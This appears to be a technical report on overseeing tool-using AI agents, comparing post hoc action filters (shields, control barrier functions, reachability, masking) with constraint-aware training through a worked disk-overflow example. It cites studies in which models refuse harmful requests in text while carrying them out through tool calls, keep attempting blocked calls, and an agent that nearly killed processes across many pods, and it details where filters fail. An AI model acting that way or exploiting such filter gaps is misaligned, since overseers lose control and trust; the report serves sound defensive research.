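# Post hoc output filtering versus constraint-aware optimisation for overseeing capable AI agents

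## The agent loop, the safe set and the two designs

An AI agent works on a task by taking actions and using the results to choose its next action. Today it is usually a language model connected to software tools, which let it do things like read a file, run a command or send a payment. Each request to a tool is a tool call. Some tool calls do irreversible damage, so whoever deploys an agent needs a way to keep it within limits.

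Post hoc output filtering uses a separate mechanism to check each action the agent proposes and stop the bad ones. Constraint-aware optimisation builds the limits into the process that produces the agent's behaviour, so that training or planning searches for the best result within them. Engineers of robots and self-driving cars choose between the same two broad designs, and control theory has precise results about that choice. How far those results apply to language models with tools is much less settled.

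Checking tool calls is already routine. Since August 2026, the coding agent Claude Code has by default on several plans sent each tool call through a classifier instead of asking the user for permission. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts, which suggests that many approve them without checking. Anthropic also had a research vendor insert one clearly dangerous command into the sessions of 1,053 paid testers. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Inside the company, the classifier stopped an agent that was about to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of running programs) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs.

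Preventing harm is easy if the agent doesn't also have to be useful, and several works start from this problem. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates* (2026) calls a filter that permits only halting "safe and useless", and sets out to forbid as little as possible while keeping the estimated risk under a limit. The problem is also familiar in robotics. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, recall prototype self-driving cars that failed to find a safe gap in moderate traffic and took the off-ramp instead.

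### Judging text and judging actions

Many filters for language models classify text as acceptable or not by its content. A filter for an agent has to judge what will happen if an action runs, and the two judgements can differ greatly. *AgentTrust* (2026) gives the example of `rm -rf /`, a command that deletes everything on a machine. Llama Guard, a widely used content classifier, judges this command by the text around it, not by the fact that the deletion is irreversible.

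Training a model to refuse harmful requests in words often doesn't stop it from carrying them out with tools. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models matched requests, once as plain chat and once with tools available. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe tool call, depending on the model. The model with the lowest figure called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe, so its low figure doesn't mean it was especially careful.

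These are fairly small models, but Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found a starker split in six models that were at the frontier when tested. In some runs, every model refused the request in its text but carried it out through tool calls. About a third of the 17,420 runs used system prompts that stressed safety, and 219 of those runs still showed the split. A filter that read only the final message would have passed all 219 as refusals.

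Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) conclude in *From Refusal to Recovery* that a guardrail should work on consequences over many steps. They add that a filter for agents has to treat refusal as an action with its own consequences. This is easy to miss in text filtering, where blocking a paragraph leaves the world as it was. But if a car is heading for an obstacle at speed, blocking the steering command causes the crash.

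### The loop and its sets

To judge an action by what follows from it, one needs a model of the world that the action changes. The usual model is a loop. At step t the world is in a state sₜ, which covers everything that bears on what can happen next: the contents of the disks, the balance of the account, the messages already sent. The agent receives an observation oₜ, which shows only part of that state. Its policy π, the rule by which it picks its next action, takes in what it has observed and done so far and returns an action aₜ. The world then moves to a new state and the loop repeats:

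oₜ → aₜ ∼ π(· | o₀, a₀, …, oₜ) → sₜ₊₁

A reward r(sₜ, aₜ) scores each step for progress on the task, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward, J(π). *AgentBoundary* (2026) models tool-using language models this way, with the valid tool calls as the actions. In Pandya and colleagues' version, an observation might be the HTML of a web page, and the agent's estimate of the state is whatever it can encode from its recent history.

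The failure set F contains the states that the system must never reach. For a shopping assistant, Pandya and colleagues suggest every bank balance below the user's monthly cost of living. Note that this describes an outcome and mentions no particular purchase. The requirement is

sₜ ∉ F for every t ≥ 0.

Being outside F is not the same as being safe. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it. It hasn't crashed yet, but no action it could take would prevent the crash. A state like that is doomed. The safe set Ω contains the states from which some policy can avoid failure for ever, and the doomed states are whatever lies in neither set:

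Ω = { s : starting from s, some policy keeps sₜ ∉ F for every t ≥ 0 }

doomed states = { s : s ∉ F and s ∉ Ω }

Control theorists call Ω the maximal controlled-invariant safe set. "Controlled-invariant" means that some policy can keep the system inside the set indefinitely, and "maximal" means that no larger set of non-failure states has this property. Smaller sets with this property are easy to find. For example, in collision avoidance in a static environment, the states in which a robot stands still without touching anything form such a set. A filter built on that set would prevent collisions, but it would also prevent the robot from ever moving.

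The last definition is the one a filter uses. The safe action set at a state contains the actions that keep the system inside Ω. In the form that Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, give it, this means

A_safe(s) = { a : every state that can follow s and a lies in Ω }.

At any state in Ω, A_safe has at least one member, or the state would be doomed. So an agent that starts in Ω and always picks from A_safe never fails. The word "every" makes the definition strict. As Hsu and colleagues explain, designers can instead require the system to avoid failure with probability at least 1 − δ, which allows some failures even when the model of the world is exactly right and so suits a robot vacuum cleaner better than a car.

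### A disk that fills up

For example, an agent has to copy files onto a disk that is d per cent full. Other programs write to the same disk, and this traffic adds 4 percentage points to d at every step, whatever the agent does. The agent has four actions. An uncompressed copy moves 3 files and adds 20 points on top of the traffic. A compressed copy moves 2 files and adds 6. Halting adds nothing further. Clean-up frees 10 points, but it needs scratch space, so it works only when d ≤ 90. The agent fails if d exceeds 100, because the disk overflows.

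| Action | Files moved | Net change in d | In the safe action set when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed copy | 3 | +24 | d ≤ 66 |
| Compressed copy | 2 | +10 | d ≤ 80 |
| Halt | 0 | +4 | d ≤ 86 |
| Clean-up | 0 | −6 (works only at d ≤ 90) | d ≤ 90 |

The safe set is d ≤ 90. If d is at most 90, clean-up works and lowers d by 6, to at most 84, where clean-up still works. A policy that only cleans up therefore never fails. If d is above 90, clean-up no longer works, and every other action raises d by at least 4. Even if the agent halts at every step, d passes 100 within three steps. For example, it goes from 91 to 95, 99 and then 103. When d is above 90 but no more than 100, the disk has not yet overflowed, but it will whatever the agent does.

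Subtraction gives each entry in the last column of the table. For example, an uncompressed copy keeps the system in the safe set only if d + 24 ≤ 90, so d ≤ 66.

Suppose the disk is 70% full and the agent proposes an uncompressed copy, which would take d to 94. A myopic filter, which checks only whether the next state is a failure, would allow it because 94 is below 100. The disk would then overflow two steps later even if the agent halted at once. Halting isn't always safe, either. At d = 88 it leads to 92, which is doomed, and only clean-up keeps the disk in the safe set. Because live traffic continues while the agent waits, a filter that always halts fails here as well as being useless, unlike in the setting where such a filter is useless but safe.

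The size of the safe set affects how useful the agent is. The states with d ≤ 50 also form a controlled-invariant set, because clean-up keeps the system inside it. A cautious engineer who built a filter on that set would forbid uncompressed copies above d = 26 and compressed ones above d = 40. This would add no safety if the rules above are exactly right and the filter reads d without error, as the example assumes. Neither assumption usually holds for real agents.

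### Where to put the constraint

A safety filter is a mechanism φ between the agent and its environment that takes the state and the proposed action and returns the action that runs, φ(s, a). Hsu and colleagues call a filter perfect if it passes every action in A_safe(s) unchanged and replaces any other with a member of that set. Engineers approximate a perfect filter in several ways, including shields, which they compute from a finite model of the environment, and control barrier functions, which limit how fast the system may approach the edge of the safe set.

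With or without such a mechanism, there are three arrangements to compare, and they differ in what training maximises.

| Arrangement | Training maximises | What runs at deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Filter at deployment only | J(π), with no filter present | φ applied to π |
| Filter in the loop | the reward that π earns with φ applied | φ applied to π |
| Constraint in the objective | J(π), subject to the constraint | π alone |

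In this report, post hoc filtering means adding a filter only at deployment, while constraint-aware optimisation means writing the constraint into the agent's objective. Training the agent with the filter in the loop falls between the two designs. The filter is still a separate mechanism that checks every action, but the agent learns with it as part of the environment. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) applies this approach to robots that play a competitive game, using the same filter in training and at deployment so that the policy learns strategies that avoid needless overrides.

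Without that experience, a policy can keep running into the filter. Oh and colleagues describe reports of controllers that repeatedly attempt an unsafe action and are overridden, an oscillation that engineers call chattering. (They also prove that, with a perfect filter in the loop, this separation need not reduce long-run performance.) Language models can behave similarly. When Cartagena and Teixeira switched on a layer that blocked forbidden tool calls and returned a denial message, less private information leaked, but the models, which had not been trained with that layer, attempted forbidden calls at the same rate as before.

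*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) gives a rough idea of how much the filter and the training method affect performance. It simulated a small quadrotor that had to trace a figure of eight within limits on position, speed and tilt, with a maximum score of 250. A controller trained without regard to the limits scored 222 unfiltered, while breaking them, and 200 with the filter added. A controller trained with the filter, and penalised each time the filter corrected it, scored 214 with the filter on. One trained without the filter but with a modest penalty for breaking the limits scored 210. The spread around each average was about 14 to 17 points, so the order of the last two means little. The controller trained with the filter came to depend on it, and its score fell to 31 when the filter was removed.

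The penalty in that experiment is a simple relative of the constraint in the objective. The more standard version is a constrained Markov decision process, in which the policy maximises expected reward while the expected total of some safety cost stays within a budget b:

maximise J(π) subject to E[total cost] ≤ b

A common method multiplies the excess cost by a weight λ, subtracts the result from the reward, and raises λ whenever the estimated cost exceeds the budget. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, points out that such training reduces the number of unsafe proposals but guarantees nothing about any single run. If each disk overflow costs 1 and the budget is 0.01, a policy that overflows the disk in one run out of a hundred satisfies the constraint. The previous definitions of safety are much stricter, since they allow no failure in any run. An optimiser can use that stricter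 requirement as its constraint, but then someone has to know which actions meet it, and a filter needs the same knowledge.

### The claim that post hoc filtering is fragile

*The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (Cao, Chang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes an architecture for agents in company software, calls post hoc filtering "inherently fragile" for two reasons. First, the checker inspects the output of an unconstrained process, so its developers must anticipate and list every possible violation, which gets combinatorially harder as the space of actions grows. Second, filtering adds safety as an afterthought, when the paper argues it should be a property of the system's structure.

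Their remedy is to project the policy onto the permitted actions before any action comes out. A set of rules, each of which maps an action to "allowed" or "not allowed", defines a permitted set C. The projected policy gives every action outside C probability zero and scales up the rest so that they sum to one:

π_safe(a | s) = π_raw(a | s) / (total probability that π_raw gives to C), for a in C

In practice, a language model writes an action token by token, and the runtime masks any token that would lead to a forbidden action. This is attractive for some constraints. If an agent may only read a database, for example, masking prevents it from emitting a write command, so nobody has to handle a rejection and retry. However, Cao and colleagues report no experiments, so only their argument supports the general claim.

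The argument is right that a blocklist misses whatever its author failed to think of, but the projection needs the same list, so any rule missing from the filter would also be missing from the mask. Similarly, in the formal-methods literature, *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) distinguishes shields that disable forbidden actions beforehand from shields that replace them afterwards, and derives both from the same set of permitted actions.

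The two can even produce identical behaviour. Take the disk at d = 70, and an agent that would pick uncompressed copy with probability 0.6, compressed copy with 0.3, and halt and clean-up with 0.05 each. Projection onto the safe actions removes the uncompressed copy and leaves 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125. A filter that rejects the uncompressed copy and has the agent draw again from the same distribution, until something passes, gives exactly those probabilities. (A real agent that receives a refusal message may well change its next proposal, and then the two diverge.)

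A bigger difficulty is that the rules defining C test only the action, even though the masking function that Cao and colleagues describe takes the state as an input. For the disk, no useful rule of that kind exists. Any permitted set that includes a copy, or even halt, allows some run in which the agent repeats that action until d passes 90. The only set that keeps every run safe contains just clean-up, so the agent never moves a file.

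Even if the rules take the state into account, the projection still isn't optimisation. It preserves the agent's order of preference among the permitted actions, which Cao and colleagues count as a virtue. Consider an agent that always takes its favourite permitted action, and that ranks uncompressed copy first, then compressed copy, then halt, with clean-up last because it moves no files and takes effort. From d = 60 it makes one uncompressed copy, which brings the disk to 84. Neither kind of copy is now permitted, so it halts (88), cleans up because nothing else is safe (82), halts twice (86, then 90), and cleans up again (84). It is back at 84 and will repeat this cycle forever without copying another file. A policy chosen to take account of the constraint would clean up at 84, make a compressed copy from 78, and keep alternating between clearing space and copying.

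So the remedy is a form of filtering. It acts on a policy trained without regard to the constraint, but does so earlier in the production of each action. The worry about listing every violation in advance still applies to both masks and filters.

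## How shields and control barrier functions choose the action that runs

Subtraction was enough to find the safe actions for the disk. Formal methods and control theory can find them for systems with many more states and less predictable surroundings. Their methods differ in how they find the safe actions and what they run in place of an unsafe one.

### Monitor, fallback and intervention rule

Hsu and colleagues show that these methods share three parts. A monitor scores the proposed action, a fallback controller can take over, and an intervention rule determines which action runs.

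The parts have to fit together in a particular way. Write π_f for the fallback controller and Δ(s, a) for the monitor's score. The monitor may give a score of zero or more only if s is not a failure and, once a has run, π_f could keep the system out of failure for ever, under every disturbance that the model allows. The intervention rule φ must then satisfy

if Δ(s, π_f(s)) ≥ 0, then Δ(s, φ(s, a)) ≥ 0 for every proposed a.

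So whenever the fallback's own action would pass the check, the action that runs passes it too. If the system starts in such a state, it never fails, because each action that runs leads to a state from which the fallback could still avoid failure, and the same argument applies there. The argument doesn't depend on the agent's policy, so the result holds for any agent, even one trying to cause a failure, but it does require the model of the world to be right.

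The fallback may never run, because the filter only has to preserve the option of running it. But a poor fallback can make the filter useless. The disk monitor can accept any action that leaves d at 90 or below when its fallback is clean-up. If the fallback is halt instead, the monitor can't accept any action, even on an empty disk, because halting for ever lets the disk fill up.

### Shields as the solution of a game

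In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield from two inputs. One is a specification in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "at the next step". The other is an abstraction, a coarse finite model of how the environment can respond to each action.

Their running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Water flows out at up to 1 litre per second, and flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while a valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each time the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for at least three seconds to limit wear. The agent's task is to save energy, and nobody knows in advance how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. The shield can be built without this information because the safety rules don't depend on energy consumption.

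An algorithm builds a game from the two inputs, the specification and the abstraction. It turns the specification into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads each observation and action and enters an error state if the sequence breaks a rule. The abstraction is also an automaton, and each state of the game pairs one state from each automaton. In every round, the environment picks an observation that the abstraction allows, and then the system picks an action. The system wins if the play never reaches an error state. The game for the tank has 602 states.

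The winning region contains the states from which the system can win whatever the environment does. To find it, the algorithm starts with every state that isn't an error, removes those from which the environment can force the system out of the remaining set, and repeats until nothing changes. On the disk, the first pass removes the levels above 96, because even halting would take them past 100. The second removes those above 92, and the third removes only those above 90, because clean-up works from 90 down. Further passes remove nothing. The remaining levels are the safe set from before, and the shield permits exactly the actions that are certain to lead into it.

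For the tank, the same calculation rules out opening the valve above 93 litres. Once open, the valve has to stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres if nothing flows out, so from 93 the level could reach 99. A myopic filter, which checks only the next second, would allow the agent to open the valve at 96 litres because that second is safe. The valve would then have to stay open for two more seconds, and the level could reach 102.

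Alshiekh and colleagues call a shield preemptive if it gives the agent a list of permitted actions before the agent chooses, and post-posed if it replaces unsafe choices afterwards. If the agent ranks several actions, the post-posed shield runs the highest-ranked safe one. A post-posed shield works with an agent that has a fixed policy and no information about the shield, while a preemptive shield needs an agent that can take the list into account.

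They also prove that the shield forbids an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, that action would create a chance of a violation that the agent could no longer remove. This proof is relative to the abstraction. If the abstraction is too coarse, the shield forbids actions that are harmless in the real environment. If it is wrong, the shield can fail, because the construction treats any play in which the environment departs from the abstraction as a win for the system. For example, the guarantee would no longer apply if the inflow surged to 3 litres per second.

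Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) point out in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the method is also limited to small, discrete state spaces, because the work of constructing such a shield grows exponentially with the number of states.

### Shields that accept some risk

A classical shield forbids any action that has any chance, however small, of leading to failure. In an uncertain environment, this can rule out most of the actions the agent would otherwise take.

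One relaxation is to limit the risk of each action. The software library presented in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) does this. It defines an action's risk as the probability of failure if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield permits any action whose risk is at most a threshold δ. If no action qualifies, it permits the least risky ones.

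However, a limit on each action doesn't limit the risk of a whole run. One of Pranger and Könighofer's code examples uses a threshold of 0.05 and looks 15 steps ahead. Suppose that at every step the agent can take a shortcut that fails immediately with probability 0.05 and otherwise leaves it perfectly safe. The shield would permit the shortcut each time, and an agent that took it 15 times would fail with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%.

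*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield fully solves this problem. The counterexample is essentially a coin toss that takes the agent to room A or room B. Each room has a harmless action and one that always causes failure, and the probability of failure must not exceed 0.5. An agent that would take the harmful action in only one room, whichever room that is, fails half the time, which is within the limit. An agent that would take it in both rooms always fails.

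Suppose the agent is in room A and proposes the harmful action. The shield can't observe what this agent would have done in room B. If it blocks the action, it may interfere with an agent that was within the limit. If it permits the action, it must block the harmful action in room B, which interferes with an agent that would have been harmless in room A. For any limit strictly between 0 and 1, Heck and colleagues give an environment like this, in which no shield can both keep every agent within the limit and leave every safe agent alone. With a limit of zero, the classical shield does both.

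Heck and colleagues propose saturated shields, which keep every agent within the limit and can't permit any further policy without losing that property. In the example, one saturated shield permits the harmful action only in room A, and another permits it only in room B. Neither is more permissive than the other, so the designer has to choose between them. Heck and colleagues base this choice on past behaviour. They start with the classical shield and add choices from an agent's logs one at a time, as long as the result stays safe.

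In one test, a drone had to make deliveries on a grid with at most a 0.2 probability of failure. An agent that ignored safety failed with probability 0.24. The classical shield removed the risk but permitted only 21% of the agent's choices. A widely used kind of probabilistic shield, which compares each action with the safest one available, permitted every choice and left the risk at 0.24. The shield built from logs permitted 66% and reduced the risk to exactly 0.2.

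Under mild assumptions, the shield in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) permits every safe policy and no unsafe ones. The impossibility result doesn't rule this out, because the agent also assigns a risk budget to every state that could follow its action. The shield checks that the expected budget doesn't exceed the current one. Before the coin toss, for example, the agent could assign a budget of 1 to room A and 0 to room B, which averages 0.5. These budgets identify the room the risk belongs to. The shield therefore works only with agents that supply budgets, unlike a filter that can be placed behind any agent.

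The same work drops the assumption that the designer knows the probabilities. It estimates a range for each one from samples and computes the shield for the worst case within those ranges. With too few samples, the ranges were sometimes too wide for any shield to exist. Shields based on single best estimates could always be computed, but they frequently broke the limit when samples were scarce.

### Control barrier functions

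Shields need a finite list of states, but a robot's position and speed vary continuously. Control barrier functions handle continuous states by assigning each one a number, h(s), which is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. The filter then limits how fast h may fall.

Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give the standard theory. It covers systems whose state changes at the rate

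ds/dt = f(s) + g(s)·a

where f describes how the state drifts by itself and g describes the effect of the action. The function h is a control barrier function if at every state there is some available action a for which

∇h(s)·(f(s) + g(s)·a) ≥ −α(h(s)).

The left-hand side is the rate at which h changes. On the right, the designer chooses α, a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the edge, h is large and can fall quickly, but at the edge the right-hand side is zero, so h cannot fall at all. Earlier versions required that h never fall anywhere, which is too strict because a robot that had moved away from an obstacle could never come closer to it again.

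Ames and colleagues state two main results, both under regularity conditions on h and the controller. Any controller that always satisfies the inequality keeps the system in the safe set, and steers it back towards the set if noise or model error pushes it out. Conversely, if the safe set is closed and bounded and some controller can keep the system inside it, then h satisfies the inequality for some choice of α, so the condition doesn't exclude any such set.

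When the agent proposes an action a_prop, the filter runs the solution of

minimise ½‖a − a_prop‖² subject to ∇h(s)·(f(s) + g(s)·a) ≥ −α(h(s)).

This is a quadratic program because it minimises a squared distance subject to a constraint that is linear in a. Computers can solve such programs fast enough to run one at every control step. If the proposed action already satisfies the constraint, the solution is that action.

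Suppose a robot drives towards a wall and can set its speed directly. Let h be the distance to the wall in metres and a the speed in metres per second, so h falls at rate a. With α(h) = 0.5h, the constraint becomes a ≤ 0.5h. If the controller keeps proposing 6 metres per second, the filter allows that speed until the wall is 12 metres away. From there the permitted speed falls with distance, to 5 metres per second at 10 metres and 2 metres per second at 4 metres, so the robot slows down smoothly. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) demonstrates the method on cruise control and lane keeping. Real actuators have limits, and if a car can't brake hard enough to meet the constraint, the quadratic program may have no solution.

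### The barrier condition on the disk

Software agents act in steps, so they need the discrete form of the condition:

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(present state), with 0 < γ ≤ 1.

Each step may use at most a fraction γ of the remaining margin, so h stays at or above zero if it starts there. With γ = 1, the next state only has to be in the safe set.

For the disk, let the margin be h = 90 − d and let γ = 0.5, so at least half the margin must remain after each action. At d = 70 the margin is 20, and a compressed copy takes d to 80 and leaves 10, which just passes. At d = 80 the margin is 10, so at least 5 must remain. Another compressed copy would take d to 90 and leave no margin, so the filter rejects it. Halting takes d to 84 and leaves 6, which passes. The rejected copy was in the safe action set, since clean-up still works at 90.

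| Action | Permitted with γ = 1 | With γ = 0.5 | With γ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed copy | d ≤ 66 | d ≤ 42 | never |
| Compressed copy | d ≤ 80 | d ≤ 70 | d ≤ 50 |
| Halt | d ≤ 86 | d ≤ 82 | d ≤ 74 |
| Clean-up | d ≤ 90 | d ≤ 90 | d ≤ 90 |

A smaller γ prevents the agent from taking some useful actions. This has no benefit if the model is exactly right, but it can help when the model is wrong. Suppose the other programs add 10 points in one step instead of 4. A compressed copy from 80, which γ = 1 permits, would end at 96, where the disk is doomed. With γ = 0.5, a compressed copy is permitted only when the disk is at 70 or below, so it would end at 86 at most. The protection is only partial, because the required margin shrinks as d approaches 90. Halting at 82, for example, would lead to 92, which is also doomed.

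The hard part is finding h. The distance to failure, h = 100 − d, isn't a barrier function for this system when γ = 0.5, because no action satisfies the condition once d is above 92. At 94, for example, the margin is 6 and at least 3 must remain, but even halting leaves only 2. The expression 90 − d works because the safe set was already known. Hsu and colleagues describe finding practical ways to compute barrier functions as an open research problem, especially for agents such as complex robots.

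### Reachability and prediction

Reachability analysis computes the safe set instead of assuming it. It starts from a margin m(s) that is negative exactly in the failure set, such as 100 − d, and solves

V(s) = min{ m(s), max over a of min over w of V(next state) }

where w stands for the disturbances that the model allows. V(s) is the smallest margin the system will ever have if the controller does its best and the disturbances do their worst. For d ≤ 90, V = 100 − d, because an agent that cleans up from now on will never have less margin than it has now. Above 90, V is negative, since the disk will overflow. The calculation therefore finds the edge at 90 by itself.

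A filter built on V lets an action run if V stays at or above zero in the worst case, and otherwise runs the action with the highest V. This is the perfect filter described earlier, but V is hard to compute. According to Hsu and colleagues, the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables, which limits the exact method to about six continuous ones. Neural networks can approximate V for larger systems, but the resulting filters come without guarantees.

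Predictive filters avoid computing the whole safe set. Before an action runs, the filter simulates the action and then the fallback controller. The action may run if the fallback reaches a small set of states known to be safe within a fixed number of steps, without a failure on the way. Otherwise, the fallback takes over, and an earlier check has already confirmed that it works from the current state.

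For the disk, the known set could be d ≤ 50, with clean-up as the fallback. Each clean-up removes 6 points, so if the filter simulates four clean-ups, it permits only actions that leave d at 74 or below. It therefore forbids making a compressed copy when d is above 64. If it simulates seven clean-ups, it permits every action in the safe action set. Simulating more clean-ups gives the agent more freedom but takes more computation.

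The approach can also work with partial knowledge. Hsu and colleagues describe a robot that explores a building without a map. The filter rejects any action that would leave the robot unable to brake to a stop within space it has already seen to be free. It needs no model of the unseen rooms because the fallback never takes the robot into them. However, the proof assumes that nothing in the building moves.

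### Replacement, projection and masking

Once a filter knows which actions are safe, it still has to decide what to do about an unsafe proposal. Krasowski and colleagues sort the methods into three groups:

- Action replacement substitutes a safe action that need not resemble the proposal. It may be the fallback's action or a random safe one.
- Action projection substitutes the safe action closest to the proposal, as the quadratic program does.
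- Action masking lets the agent choose only among safe actions, as a preemptive shield does.

The choice of method can greatly change the agent's behaviour, even when the set of safe actions is the same. In this example, the disk is at d = 70 and the agent from before picks uncompressed copy with probability 0.6, compressed copy with 0.3, and halt and clean-up with 0.05 each. Only the uncompressed copy is unsafe. The table shows what runs under each method with the barrier-free safe action set.

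| Method | Compressed copy | Halt | Clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement by the fallback (clean-up) | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Replacement by a random safe action | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Projection, by net change in d | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Masking | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

All four are equally safe, but the agent spends most of its time cleaning up when the fallback is the replacement, and nearly always copies files when projection is used.

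### Two meanings of minimal intervention

Engineers often call a safety filter minimally invasive, which can mean two things. It can mean that the filter forbids as few actions as possible. Alshiekh and colleagues call this minimum interference, and the perfect filter also has this property. It can also mean that the filter changes the action as little as possible when it intervenes, which the quadratic program achieves.

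A filter that forbids fewer actions may have to make more abrupt corrections. Suppose a robot is driving towards a wall at 6 metres per second and can stop instantly. A filter that forbids as little as possible would let it keep that speed right up to the wall, then cut the speed to zero. A control barrier function that starts to intervene 12 metres away forbids many more speeds, but it slows the robot gradually.

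People seem to prefer filters that correct them gradually. *Safety with Agency* (Lidard et al., 2025) had 83 people drive in a racing simulator and compared a filter that makes the smallest sufficient change to the driver's input with one that intervenes only at the last moment. The smallest-change filter did better on drivers' sense of control, comfort and overall satisfaction, and was at least as robust. So a last-moment filter may feel more intrusive to the person it overrides, even though it forbids the fewest actions.

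Making the smallest change requires a way to measure the distance between actions. For a steering angle or a speed, subtraction is enough. This also works when a language model issues numerical commands to a machine. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of such systems, describes barrier filters that adjust these commands before they reach the motors. But Krasowski and colleagues note that it may be impossible to define a suitable distance for discrete actions.

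Even in the disk example, which safe action is closest to the proposed one depends on how distance is measured. Suppose the agent proposes a compressed copy at d = 84, where only halt and clean-up are safe. Halt is closer by net change in d, because it adds 4 points and the copy adds 10, while clean-up removes 6. The two are equally close by files moved, since neither moves any. Clean-up is closer by what the agent is trying to achieve, because it makes room for a compressed copy at the next step. Safety theory gives no reason to prefer any one of these measures. Counting changed characters would be an even worse measure for text commands, because a command that deletes one temporary folder can differ by only a few characters from one that deletes the whole disk.

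Forbidding as few actions as possible doesn't require a measure of distance between actions, because one filter is less restrictive than another if it permits everything the other does and more. This meaning is therefore easier to apply to tool calls. But once some risk is acceptable, there may be several least restrictive filters and no best one, as the saturated shields show.

### A barrier function for text

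Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), in *CBF-LLM*, tried to bring minimal intervention to a language model's text. They treat the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. The aim was to keep the text positive in tone, and a sentiment classifier based on the language model RoBERTa supplied the barrier function:

h(text) = score for positive − the larger of the scores for negative and neutral.

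The text generator was Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. At each step, the filter goes through the possible next tokens, starting with the most probable, and has the classifier score the text with each token added. A token passes if h(new text) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(current text), the same condition as for the disk. Once a set number of tokens have passed, the filter masks all the others, rescales the remaining probabilities and draws the next token. The model doesn't need retraining, but the filter has to run the classifier many times for every token.

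Miyaoka and Inoue compared barrier filters with γ = 0.3 and γ = 0.8 against a plain blacklist, which is the case γ = 1, and against no filter. If the present text scores 0.8, the next one must score at least 0.56 with γ = 0.3, at least 0.16 with γ = 0.8, and at least 0 with the blacklist. For any text with a positive score, the barrier filter therefore forbids every token that the blacklist forbids, and may forbid others. Yet they report that the barrier filter completed the task with fewer interventions. A plausible reason is that it corrects the text early, before most of the likely continuations have become unacceptable.

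Masking doesn't need a distance between tokens, but it still makes the smallest change in one sense. Among all probability distributions that avoid the forbidden tokens, the rescaled one is closest to the model's original distribution in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. So for an agent that chooses at random, a designer can measure the change to its probabilities without having a way to compare individual actions. But this measure doesn't account for consequences, so a harmless substitute and a harmful one count the same if the model gave them equal probability.

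The guarantee covers only the classifier's score, so text that the classifier misjudges can pass. It also assumes that some token always satisfies the condition, which Miyaoka and Inoue don't prove for their classifier. *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* addresses that assumption in a different setting, a continuous-time model of a language model in which the filter controls only the first token. In that model, any function that meets mild conditions is a barrier function. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, object that such filters can let the text drift arbitrarily close to the toxicity threshold, which leaves little room for error. Their version enforces a fixed distance from the threshold, but they have tested it only in simulations on a small transformer.

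Text is also an unusually easy case because the next state is always the current text plus one token, so the only uncertainty is in h. When an agent sends an email or deletes a database table, the filter has to predict the result as well as judge whether it is acceptable.

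## When no permitted action is left

A filter that rejects an action must replace it with another. Doing nothing is also an action, which control engineers usually write as an input of zero, and a filter may reject that too in some states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) defines its filter only for states that have at least one safe action. That is reasonable in a proof, but a deployed agent that ends up in a state with no safe action still has to do something.

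In the earlier disk examples, the agent can run out of permitted actions for four reasons. The reason matters because clean-up would still prevent an overflow in some cases, but nothing would in others.

| Cause | Where the filter gets stuck | Could any action still prevent an overflow? |
|---|---|---|
| It looks only one step ahead | d = 98 | No |
| Its barrier function is invalid | d = 94 | No |
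| It can't verify an action that is safe | d = 85 | Yes, clean-up |
| Its rules conflict | every level | Up to d = 90, clean-up, but another rule forbids it |

### Looking only one step ahead

As before, a myopic filter at d = 70 permits an uncompressed copy, which takes the disk to 94, and then a halt, which takes it to 98. From there, another halt would take the disk to 102, either kind of copy would take it higher, and clean-up no longer works, so the filter refuses every action. The mistake came two steps earlier, when the filter permitted a copy that a filter built on the safe set would have refused.

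Alshiekh and colleagues compare this to a car that is driving towards a cliff and has to slow down long before anything abnormal happens. They prove that, if the abstraction is right, their shields always leave the agent at least one permitted action, because every state in the winning region has an action that keeps the system in that region.

### An invalid barrier function

The distance to failure, h = 100 − d, needs no calculation, but it fails as a barrier function for the disk when γ = 0.5. Changing γ doesn't help at d = 98, because even a halt would take h from 2 to −2, and the most lenient choice, γ = 1, still requires h to be at least zero.

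With γ = 0.5, a filter that uses this function can permit a series of actions that leaves the agent with no permitted action. Starting at d = 70, a compressed copy cuts the margin from 30 to 20, and another cuts it to 10. A halt then cuts it to 6, at d = 94. The filter permits all three steps because each keeps at least half the margin. At d = 94, no action keeps half the margin, and the disk is already doomed.

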